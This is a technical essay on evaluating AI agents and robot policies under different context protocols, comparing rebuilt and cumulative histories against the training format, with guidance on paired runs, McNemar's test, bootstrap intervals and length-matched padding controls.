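Each figure averages two training runs, so the differences of three points could be due to chance. The differences at one and two steps are much too large to be due to chance. All 50 policies in the wider study, which varied model size and the amount of data, did worse when cut to one or two steps.

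The ten-step policies were trained on some one-step contexts, since their training windows included every history length from one to ten. They were trained much more on longer histories, in which earlier frames could help them track motion. An evaluator should therefore find out how often a format occurred in training, as well as whether it occurred at all.

Yang and colleagues also tested a task that seems to need history. A robot must rearrange three blocks in a series of swaps, pressing a button after each one, and the current view doesn't determine the next swap in the demonstrated sequence. Cutting the history from about 146 seconds to 8 lowered success from 95% to 28%, but all 24 episodes that required only one swap still succeeded. Nobody trained a short-history policy on this task, so the evidence that it needs history comes from its design and this pattern of failures. The size of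 the drop alone would not be enough evidence, since the kitchen policies also lost a large share of their successes.

### When retraining gives a misleading answer

The retraining test is more informative when the new policy succeeds, because success with a short context proves that the task can be done that well without the history. Failure could mean either that the task needs the history or that the training went badly.

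Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *CroSTAta*. They trained a robot policy with 15 steps of history, then shortened the history at inference. Performance declined only modestly on a peg-insertion task and sometimes improved on a cube-stacking task. Policies trained on short histories did worse, especially with one or three earlier steps. Taken at face value, these results are the reverse of the WorldToken result and suggest that the policies needed history in training but not at inference.

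Minelli and colleagues suspect that their training procedure hurt the policies with short histories. To encourage each policy to use its history, they hid the camera images for several consecutive steps in each training sequence. When a policy had only one or three earlier steps, this may have removed too much of the information it had to learn from. The policy trained with no history had no images hidden, and it did better than both short-history policies. That supports their explanation, though they didn't retrain the short-history policies with all images visible.

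Too little data can have a similar effect. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies on robot tasks, with a separate policy for each context length. (A diffusion policy produces actions by refining random noise.) On two tasks that a policy can solve with a short context, fitting a nut onto a peg and pushing a T-shaped block, long-context policies did worse than short-context ones when demonstrations were scarce, but the difference shrank as the researchers added data. On a third task, lifting an object, context length made no difference at any amount of data.

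Agarwal and colleagues' most instructive task requires memory. A robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, moves away, and then has to push the block back to the side it came from. With only 24 demonstrations, the long-context policies did worse than the short-context ones, even though a policy without memory can only guess the side. The researchers therefore scored the pushing separately from the choice of side. When long-context policies pushed the block to the centre and back, they usually chose the correct side. They had learned to use the history but not to push reliably, and with 48 demonstrations they did much better. Judged only by the overall success rate on the smaller dataset, memory would have seemed harmful.

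Agarwal and colleagues also reduced the problem by varying the context length during training. In one version, 80% of the training steps used the full length and the rest used a random shorter one. In another, training began with short contexts and gradually added longer ones. When data was scarce, this brought long-context policies up to the level of the best short-context policy. It might also make policies less sensitive to the evaluator's choice of protocol, but the researchers leave changing the length at inference to future work.

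Comparing protocols by how well the policy predicts actions in held-out demonstrations, rather than by full runs, can pick the wrong protocol. In the kitchen tasks, prediction error kept falling as the context grew from one step to ten, but success was highest at five. Agarwal and colleagues saw a clearer conflict on the nut-and-peg task, where longer contexts lowered both the prediction error and the success rate. They used a different network design and little data, and they warn that the result comes from single training runs. Prediction error is measured on an expert's history, so it doesn't show how well the policy acts on a history that includes its own deviations, as it must when running.

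### Models that trained on one turn

Language models often learn to reason through training in which the model receives a problem, gives one answer, and gets a reward if the answer is correct. A user who replies "try again" puts the model in a context that this training never included.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, used single-turn reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They then gave it up to five attempts at each problem, asking it only to try again after a wrong answer. On nearly 70% of the problems it failed, all five answers were identical. They also compared published models before and after this kind of training, and the share of distinct answers fell in every case. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it fell from 38.0% to 15.4%.

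Part of this apparent failure to use the conversation could occur without any conversation, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.93, it will give that answer five times in a row about 70% of the time (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70), even if each attempt starts from a fresh context. Liu, Wang and colleagues make a general version of this argument, proving that the probability of two independent answers matching is at least e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Before attributing the repetition to the unfamiliar context, an evaluator should measure how often the model repeats itself across separate conversations.

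To fix this, they included the retries in training, rewarded later successes less, and penalized repeated answers. This raised success by up to 14% over single-turn training.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, dispute that comparison. The multi-turn model made its attempts in one conversation, where it could see that its earlier answers were wrong, while the single-turn model made the same number of attempts independently, so the comparison changed both the training and the test context. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. In another comparison, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same five-turn test, and the multi-turn model still did more than 6% better in relative terms.

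Liu, Song and colleagues then ran their own experiment with the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on school-level arithmetic problems. They compared single-turn training with three kinds of multi-turn training, testing each model with eight turns of feedback and with eight independent attempts. Single-turn training did well on both tests. Multi-turn training had no clear advantage over it on the feedback test and did worse on independent attempts.

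The independent test allowed eight attempts at each prompt, but it set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable text each time. The eight attempts should therefore be nearly identical, so the test mostly measured whether the first answer was correct. Multi-turn training apparently produced models that needed the retries to catch up.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the rewards. In two of the three multi-turn versions, a correct answer received the same reward on the eighth attempt as on the first, so training did little to encourage correct first answers. The third version gave less reward for later answers, as Liu, Wang and colleagues had done, and it lost less accuracy on independent attempts.

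The type of task matters too. Liu, Song and colleagues distinguish tasks where the original question contains everything the model needs from tasks where each turn adds something the model needs. School arithmetic problems are the first type, because a model can ignore its failed attempt and start again. Şenol's problems are the second type, because the user revealed them piece by piece. Good results on retries are therefore poor evidence that a single-turn model will perform well on a long task that requires building on earlier steps. Both studies of retries also trained only small models, with at most 7 billion parameters.

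### Training on the current state alone

Training can also make rebuilt context the format a model is used to. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) trained language models on Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs). In all three puzzles, the current board is a complete state. One group of models trained on the current board alone, and a second group trained on the current board plus all earlier boards and moves. Yuan and Xie then hid the earlier boards and moves from the second group.

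These are the average success rates for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Context in training | Context in the test | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and current board | Same | 89.1% | 58.2% | 44.2% |
| History and current board | Current board only | 39.2% | 3.1% | 26.6% |
| Current board only | Same | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The pattern from the kitchen tasks is stronger in Sokoban. The model trained with history almost never succeeded without it, although another model solved three-quarters of the puzzles from the board alone. The last row understates the difference, because those models worked from boards that a second model had predicted, while the other two rows used the true boards.

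Yuan and Xie instead conclude that the history contributes comparatively little, because hiding the current board brought every score close to zero. This shows that the current board matters more, but the drop from 58.2% to 3.1% without the history is hard to call small. The better explanation is that the model had learned to act only when the history was there.

Models trained on the board alone also scored higher than models trained with the history, which Yuan and Xie attribute to reinforcement learning. A policy that learns by trial and error has to encounter enough of its possible inputs, and the number of possible histories grows much faster than the number of states. Ten moves with two options each can produce 1,024 histories, many of which may lead to the same board. Under imitation learning, which provides the good moves directly, the advantage mostly shrank. In Sokoban, models scored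 56.2% with the board alone and 53.6% with the history, and in Sudoku a smaller model did better with the history.

Yuan and Xie required these models to output each move without written reasoning, because models that could reason tended to work out future boards for themselves. The results may therefore not carry over to agents that reason at length before acting.

### Using the training format as the reference

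An evaluator should first find g_train. For an open model, the best sources are the training code and a few saved training inputs. They should show whether each example covered a whole run or one step, how much history it contained, whether it kept earlier reasoning, and what happened at the length limit. These details differ between models. Lian and colleagues note that many coding harnesses discard a model's reasoning after each step, while MiniMax, which developed the model M2, says that agents need their full history, including the reasoning. If training mixed several formats, the evaluator should record roughly how often each occurred.

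The next step is to run that format as a reference arm, the set of runs that all the others are compared with. The harness has to reproduce the format exactly, including message labels and field order. Comparing one harness input with a saved training input, token by token, will catch most mistakes. If the developers published a score from the end of training, the reference arm should come close to it on the same tasks.

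The evaluator can then treat every other protocol g as a shift away from the reference and report J(π, g_train) − J(π, g) for each. For the version of Wang and colleagues' model that trained on three steps, a direct comparison of cumulative and rebuilt context would not include the format the model was trained on, and whichever protocol happened to suit its three-step training better might win. With the three-step format as a reference, the evaluator can measure how much performance drops under each protocol.

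A difference from the reference doesn't prove that unfamiliarity is the cause, since the new protocol may also remove information or lengthen the context. The strongest test is to train a second policy under g, with the same data and amount of training, and run it under g. If the second policy matches the reference arm, the task didn't require what g removed. If it fails, the evaluator should check whether it learned the basic skills, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

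If the policy can't be retrained, it may still be possible to adapt the context to it. *CoMem* (2026) keeps the agent's weights fixed and trains a separate model to summarise the older history. The summariser's reward increases as the agent's next action gets closer to the one it chose with the full history. This could show that a short context can preserve the agent's behaviour, but not that the task requires everything in the summary.

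An outside evaluator of a closed model usually has to rely on what the developer discloses. Based on OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra's training, Provider Adapter is the closer of the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses to a reference arm for that model. The gap between the two scores is then the drop in score from moving the model to Standard. Nobody outside OpenAI can train a version of the model under Standard, so how much of that drop is due to unfamiliarity with Standard remains unknown.

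## Measuring the gap with paired runs

To measure a protocol gap, an evaluator runs one policy on the same tasks under both protocols and compares the results task by task. The procedure is:

1. Freeze the weights. Both arms should use the same saved model, or the same dated version of a hosted one. If the provider offers no dated version, alternating between the arms spreads the effect of an unannounced update across both.
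2. Start each task from the same state in both arms, with the same random seed.
3. Set the same limits on steps, time and reply length.
4. Run every task several times in each arm.
5. Choose the primary measure and the statistical test before the first scored run. An evaluator who records success, steps, tokens and time can often find one that favours either protocol.

Saving the starting state before the policy acts lets researchers check later that paired runs started from the same state. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) gave paired runs of a robot arm the same seeds and planned to confirm that the starting positions agreed to within 0.1 millimetres. But the software recorded the first position after the arm had begun to move, so the arm's recorded positions matched in only 1 of 100 cases. The seeds and the position of a second, stationary arm matched in all 100. Tu then used a test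 that ignores the pairing, as the plan required, and reached the same conclusions.

### Why matching seeds stop matching

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the software takes the next number whenever it needs one. Suppose the floor in the grid game is slippery and each move fails one time in ten. If the robot makes one extra move under rebuilt context, every later random number applies to a different move than it does under cumulative context.

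Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe this problem in epidemic simulations. Adding a vaccine that does nothing can change who falls ill, because each check on whether the vaccine worked uses up a random number, so later events get different ones. They solve this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as a meeting between two particular people on a particular day. An event that occurs in both runs then gets the same number each time. An evaluator who controls the simulator can use the same method, although it doesn't help with events that occur in only one run.

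Language models add randomness of their own. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per setting on 500 software problems. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. Setting the temperature to 0 only delayed the divergence, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. The agent then proposed to "search" for a piece of code in one run and failed the task, while in the other it proposed to "check" the source code and solved it.

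Lowering the temperature can also change the policy's ability. One model solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

Matching seeds therefore gives both arms the same start but different random outcomes afterwards. The average difference is still a valid estimate, but noisier than perfect matching would give.

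### Single steps and whole episodes

Once two runs diverge, a difference in episode success depends on both how well the policy chooses in a given state and which states it reaches. To measure the choices alone, the evaluator can save states from correct runs, along with the record leading up to each one. The evaluator then builds each protocol's context from that record and scores only the next action. The next test starts from another saved state, so a mistake doesn't affect later scores.

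*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on chains of table operations. The full view gave the model the contents of every table so far, while the compact view gave it only the contents that the next correct operation needed, which is partly a hint. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on four-step tasks, attempted sixteen-step tasks. From the fifth step on, it chose the right action in 50.4% of the saved states with the full view and 98.3% with the compact view. It completed 0 of 20 tasks with the full view and 18 of 20 with the compact view.

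However, one-step accuracy doesn't reliably predict success. In the same experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model with the compact view chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 82.1% for a 27-billion-parameter model with the full view, but each completed 16 of 20 tasks. The harness allowed 32 attempts at 16 operations and rejected invalid calls without damaging anything, so a model could recover from mistakes. Recovery was much rarer in *Where to Look* (2026), where a policy had to move to a target viewpoint. The policy matched the expert's action 72.1% of the time but succeeded in only 9.4% of episodes, each about 30 decisions long. It had been trained only on states that the expert reached.

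A one-step score can also penalise good actions. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a constructed example in which two actions are valid but the demonstration contains only one. A policy's agreement with the demonstration rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while its chance of choosing a valid action falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

Episode success should usually be the primary measure, because it counts any route that works. One-step accuracy on saved states helps to interpret it. If one-step accuracy also differs between the protocols, the context is changing the policy's choices even when the state is the same. If only episode success differs, the evaluator should look at how the policy handles the states that its own mistakes lead to.

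### The paired difference and its interval

Suppose the evaluator runs each of n tasks K times in each arm. For task i, let d_i be the average score under one protocol minus the average score under the other. The estimated gap is

D = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n.

Comparing within tasks reduces noise because a task that is hard under one protocol is often hard under the other. If A and B are a task's average scores in the two arms,

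Var(D) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n,

so the more the two scores rise and fall together, the more precise the estimate. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The usual unpaired formula called for a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

A *bootstrap* gives an interval around D. The evaluator draws n tasks at random from the original n, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a task is drawn, all its runs from both arms are included. The evaluator recalculates D, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) did this for 200 pairs of coding tasks with three runs per condition. Drawing single runs instead would treat three attempts at one task as three separate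 tasks, which usually makes the interval too narrow.

Extra runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. The variance of D can also be written as

Var(D) = (V + W/K) / n,

where V measures how much the true gap varies from task to task and W is the run-to-run variance of the two arms added together. Once W/K is small compared with V, only more tasks will help much. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that with typical run-to-run variation on their 500 problems, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes about nine runs per arm, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Those figures apply to the same 500 problems and don't cover the uncertainty about how other problems would turn out.

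An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. If a protocol gains 12 tasks out of 48 and loses 12 others, the gap is zero although half of the outcomes changed. *After the Fix* (2026) therefore reports the share of reversed outcomes, (gains + losses)/n, beside the difference, (gains − losses)/n. Some reversals would happen even between two runs of the same protocol, so telling how many the protocol caused requires repeated runs.

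### McNemar's exact test

With a single pass-or-fail result per task in each arm, the standard choice is McNemar's exact test. It uses only the tasks on which the arms disagree. Let b be the number solved only under one protocol and c the number solved only under the other. If the protocol makes no difference, each of these tasks is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

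p = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)),

where X is the number of heads in b + c fair tosses.

For example, Şenol tested Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the same 48 mathematics problems as GPT-4o-mini, both with Mistral-7B's own earlier replies in the context (cumulative context) and without them (fresh prefix).

| | Solved with its own replies | Not solved with them |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without its own replies | 1 | 16 |
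| Not solved without them | 2 | 29 |

The arms disagree on 18 tasks. Eighteen fair coin tosses have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 equally likely sequences, and 1 + 18 + 153 = 172 of them contain at most two heads. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2 × 172 / 262,144, or about 0.001.

The bootstrap can overstate the evidence for a difference when the arms disagree on few tasks. Suppose a protocol gains four tasks out of 48 and loses none. Only about 1.5% of resamples would leave out all four, so the 95% interval would exclude zero. But four fair coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight, so the exact test gives p = 0.125. The exact test is better for single pass-or-fail runs with few disagreements. Averages over several runs aren't simply pass or fail, so the bootstrap is the natural choice for them. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) follows this split, using McNemar's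 test for questions answered once and the bootstrap for agents run three times.

*SudoBench* (2026) warns that pooling several models in one test counts each task once per model, which makes the p-value too small. Pooling Şenol's three models would be a mistake for this reason. Across the three, 34 results favour the fresh prefix and 5 favour cumulative context, but they all come from the same 48 tasks.

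Separate tests have a different problem, since each one adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. Comparing every pair of four protocols also takes six tests. Holm's correction controls the risk of false positives by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on.

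### Şenol's two studies

The Mistral-7B result comes from Study 1, the first of two studies in which Şenol fixed the main tests in advance. Şenol drew the 48 problems without using any model output. Each reply had to end with either a number or a statement that the model needed more information. The primary measure was success on the last turn, when the user had supplied everything.

| Model | Fresh prefix | Cumulative context | Difference (95% interval) | Solved only under fresh prefix / only under cumulative | p after Holm's correction |
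|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 0.688 | 0.208 (0.063 to 0.354) | 12 / 2 | 0.026 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.958 | 0.854 | 0.104 (0.000 to 0.208) | 6 / 1 | 0.125 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.354 | 0.063 | 0.292 (0.146 to 0.438) | 16 / 2 | 0.004 |

Keeping the replies in the context clearly lowered the performance of GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn when its earlier requests were in the context, and to answer when they weren't.

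The result for Llama-4 Scout is inconclusive and doesn't show that there is no effect. A study of n tasks has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 × s/√n at the 5% level, where s is the standard deviation of the d_i. For Llama-4 Scout s is about 0.37, so a study of 48 tasks could reliably detect a gap of about 15 points but not one of 10. Detecting a 10-point gap would take roughly 100 tasks.

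Study 2 used 100-turn conversations like the earlier stock-keeping example, with new events and a question at every turn. Accuracy might fall just because the questions get harder, so Şenol built a scale of 12 difficulty levels and chose suitable levels for each model by testing it on single questions. Each model then completed 30 conversations under cumulative context and under a *verified state summary*, the kind of rebuilt context that the solver wrote in that example.

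| Model | Cumulative, turns 1–5 | Cumulative, turns 6–20 | Cumulative, turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 | Gap over all 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

With the full history, accuracy collapsed even in the conversations that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions can't explain the drop. Over turns 21 to 100 of those conversations, accuracy was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

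Şenol treated each conversation, rather than each turn, as an independent unit because an early error can affect many later answers. The formal test covered only Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B because Şenol had already seen GPT-4o-mini's summary results when choosing the analysis. The gaps for both tested models had p < 0.001 after correction.

These gaps are very large, but Şenol warns that the summary arm "tests a mitigation, not a mechanism". The summary shortens the context, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies a correct state, all at once. It also makes the work easier, since the model only has to update a correct ledger by one turn instead of reconstructing up to 100 turns of changes. Study 2 had no fresh-prefix arm, so it can't show how much of the collapse came from the model's own replies. It does support the practical advice to keep the state of such tasks in a verified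 store outside the conversation. A summary that the model wrote itself would probably help less than the solver's.

### When the weights change too

Tu's experiment shows how far an estimate of the protocol gap can shift when the weights also change. Tu tested whether past experience is more useful in the weights or in the context. A model that takes images and text guided a robot arm towards a cube. In the context version, each episode began with written lessons and images from similar past attempts.

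With the weights fixed, adding the lessons raised success from 15 to 49 episodes out of 100, a gap of 34 points with a 95% interval of 21 to 45. Tu hadn't registered that comparison as a formal test. The registered one set the same 49 successes against 26 by a model with different weights, which had trained on text containing the gist of the lessons and received none in its context. The difference was 23 points, which can be split as follows:

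49 − 26 = (49 − 15) − (26 − 15) = 34 − 11.

The 23-point difference equals the effect of the context minus the 11-point difference between the two models when neither receives lessons. The registered comparison fairly tests which complete system works better, but it underestimates the protocol gap. It would have overestimated the gap if the second model had scored below 15. Registering the comparison in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing it after seeing the results, but it doesn't separate the effect of the context from the effect of the weights.

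Tu later preregistered and ran more comparisons with the same weights. Adding the lessons raised the success of three other trained versions from 25 to 53, from 26 to 53 and from 19 to 55 out of 100, gaps of 27 to 36 points. On a harder reaching task, a policy with fixed weights succeeded 14 times without lessons and 20 times with them. The interval for that gap runs from −4.5 to 16.4 points, so the result is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one.

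### How a comparison goes wrong

Scores near the ceiling or the floor leave few tasks on which the protocols can disagree. Llama-4 Scout solved 46 of 48 problems under fresh prefix, so cumulative context could gain at most two. Evaluators can avoid this by first adjusting the difficulty on separate tasks. In Study 2, Şenol dropped a subject for a model if its accuracy there was too high, too low or didn't fall as questions got harder. Gemma 4 31B, a stronger model, still scored above the target range on the hardest questions available, so it could not be included. A score is at the floor if it is no better than that of a policy that picks actions at random.

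If the harness counts unreadable replies as wrong actions, a formatting problem under one protocol looks like a loss of ability. The sign of this is a much higher rate of unreadable or empty replies in one arm. Şenol recorded invalid replies separately and repeated the Study 1 analysis without the tasks whose final reply had an invalid format. The effects for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B remained. It is best to report results both with and without such tasks, because the protocol may have caused the invalid replies, and dropping them would then hide part of its effect.

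A reply limit can cause empty replies, as it did with the ARC-AGI-3 summaries. While collecting training data, Tu gave a model 400 tokens to review each episode. This was enough on the simpler task, but the harder task's longer prompt led to empty reviews in all eight episodes. In a paired run, the same failure could affect the arm with cumulative context but not the arm with rebuilt context.

Time limits can also affect the arms unequally. Tu's simulator silently reset the scene after 24 seconds, and the harness let the episode continue in the new scene. Counting only successes before the reset lowered the score from 15 to 12 without lessons and from 49 to 48 with them, so the gap grew from 34 to 36 points. In the registered comparison, the gap grew from 23 to 29 because more of the other model's successes came after the reset. To find such problems, an evaluator can plot run lengths in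 each arm and look for a cluster at the limit.

A single run per condition doesn't show how much the result would change on a rerun, a limitation that also affects the published ARC-AGI-3 scores. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation, but Bjarnason and colleagues still found that overall scores on their 500 problems differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. One run per task can't show which tasks the protocol affected, but it can be enough to establish a large average gap, as in Şenol's Study 1, because McNemar's test allows for chance in each outcome.

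## Controlling for context length with padding

A cumulative context is longer than a rebuilt one and puts the current state later in the input. By turn 20 of the grid game, the line giving the robot's square might come thousands of tokens in, whereas in a rebuilt context it comes right after the rules. Either difference could lower a policy's score even if nothing in the history misled it. To test for this, an evaluator can pad the rebuilt context with uninformative filler, or replace the history in the cumulative context with filler of the same length.

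### Two extra arms

For example, if a run has 20 past turns of 150 tokens each, and the last turn ends with the current observation, the cumulative context holds 3,000 tokens after the rules. If the rebuilt context describes the same state in 200 tokens, it needs 2,800 tokens of padding (uninformative text) to be equally long.

The other arm, *length-matched neutralisation*, keeps the cumulative context's length but replaces the model's replies with neutral text. If the model wrote 60 of the 150 tokens in each turn and the environment supplied the rest, the evaluator replaces each reply with 60 tokens of filler, such as "Acknowledged." repeated.

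| Arm | Input after the rules | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 20 turns, ending with the current observation | 3,000 |
| Neutralised cumulative | The same turns, with filler in place of the model's 1,200 tokens | 3,000 |
| Padded rebuilt | 2,800 tokens of padding, then the current state | 3,000 |
| Rebuilt | The current state | 200 |

If the harness also adds the 200-token state description to the end of the cumulative context, that context grows to 3,200 tokens, so the padding has to grow to 3,000.

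The padding should grow during the run as well. At turn 5 the cumulative context holds only 750 tokens, so the rebuilt context needs 550 tokens of padding, not 2,800. To find the right amount, the harness can keep a full record of the padded run without sending it to the model, count the record's tokens at each step, and pad the rebuilt context to the same length. The evaluator can't copy the lengths from the paired run because the two runs soon diverge.

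Suppose the policy scores clearly higher under rebuilt context than under cumulative context. The two extra arms then suggest these readings:

| Padded rebuilt scores like | Neutralised cumulative scores like | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt | Rebuilt | The content of the model's earlier replies causes the gap |
| Cumulative | Cumulative | Length or position causes the gap |
| Something in between | Something in between | Both contribute, and dividing the gap between them takes further work |
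| Rebuilt | Cumulative | Neither is the cause, which leaves the old observations, the turn format and the wording of the current state |
| Cumulative | Rebuilt | The padding does harm that an equally long history doesn't, so the evaluator should try other padding |

Shortening the cumulative context is not a substitute for padding, because it usually removes information too. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on tasks with up to 32 steps. Success declined faster with task length when the harness carried a state forward and kept only a window of recent history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline. But the model may have done worse because the shorter context lacked something it needed. (Mittal's "padded" arm contains no filler. It gives the model all the operations in a single turn.)

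### What to add and where to put it

The choice of padding can matter more than the amount. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one incorrectly written sentence in a list of up to 100 Korean sentences. Accuracy fell as the list grew. To test whether the longer prompt was responsible, they tried four kinds of padding, each placed before or after the task. The table shows the change in accuracy with 100 sentences from their easier set, with the padding in whichever position was worse for the model.

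| Padding | Total tokens | HyperCLOVAX-Think | EXAONE 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,390 | – | – | – |
| Korean prose about astronomy | 5,010 | −9.4 points | −5.0 | +0.1 |
| The same prose in English | 4,344 | −48.2 | −19.1 | +0.1 |
| Rows of symbols | 4,772 | −15.5 | −5.2 | 0.0 |
| Numbered list of empty Korean phrases | 4,016 | −1.9 | −6.8 | 0.0 |

Testing HyperCLOVAX-Think with only English prose as padding would suggest that long inputs ruin its performance, while using only the numbered list would suggest that length hardly matters. English prose did the most harm although it was shorter than the Korean prose and the symbols, so length can't be the main reason. Lee and Son counted tokens with one tokenizer for every model, so the counts are approximate, but counting error is unlikely to explain a 46-point difference.

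Each common type of padding has its own drawback. Whitespace carries almost no meaning, but many tokenizers merge a run of spaces into a few tokens, so the evaluator should measure its length after tokenization. Unrelated prose looks more like ordinary input but may distract the model. Repeated acknowledgements fit naturally into a conversation, but the model might continue the pattern. In the grid game it could reply "Acknowledged." instead of moving, so the evaluator should count invalid replies in that arm. Masked tokens occupy positions in the input, but the software stops the network from attending to them. They come closest to changing only position, but using them requires control over how the model runs.

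The padding should go between the rules and the current state, so that the state appears where it would in a cumulative context. Padding placed after the state can have a different effect. In *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), inserting meaningless symbols between a question and its answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, but inserting them before the question gave no improvement.

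A single block of padding also removes the turn structure of a cumulative context. To check whether this matters, the evaluator can run a second padded arm that splits the filler into 20 short exchanges. Neutralisation can keep the original turns. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with "[Response provided]", so that user and assistant messages still alternated. A judge model rated the new responses as modestly worse than responses written with the full history. The placeholder is much shorter than most replies, so the comparison changes length as well as content.

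Prompts should be matched by token count, using the tokenizer of the model under test. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests whether a model's choice among six actions follows the part of the state that ought to decide it. In a small audit, Jia padded the prompts for each event to identical token counts and fixed the length of the reply. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.900 with the relevant state, while a control without the state, which followed only the usual mix of actions, scored 0.325. Because the lengths were matched, they can't explain the difference in scores.

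The audit covered only 40 events and one very small model. In Jia's larger experiments, total token counts and response times still differed by more than the preset limits. The audit also compared having the state with not having it, so it demonstrates a matching method but doesn't estimate a protocol gap.

### What length does by itself

The best-known evidence that context length alone can hurt performance comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question and put filler between the two. To check that the models could still find the evidence, they separately asked two small open models to recite the evidence and question word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them dropped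 by 24.2%.

The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with whitespace and then with masked tokens. The table gives accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
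| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Coding | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The models could attend to the same text in both conditions, so the loss must come from the greater distance between the evidence and the question. In another test, Du and colleagues put whitespace in front of the evidence and the question, which is the arrangement closest to a padded rebuilt context. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

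Larger commercial models did better with whitespace. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly, and Gemini's mathematics score rose by 6 to 9 points. But a Claude model's score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its replies probably weren't valid answers.

Newer models can show the same weakness as these older models. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems and labelled the plays as old data.

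| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with padding | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. On a set of difficult science questions, the same treatment lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 78.3% to 57.6% but left Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 89.6%.

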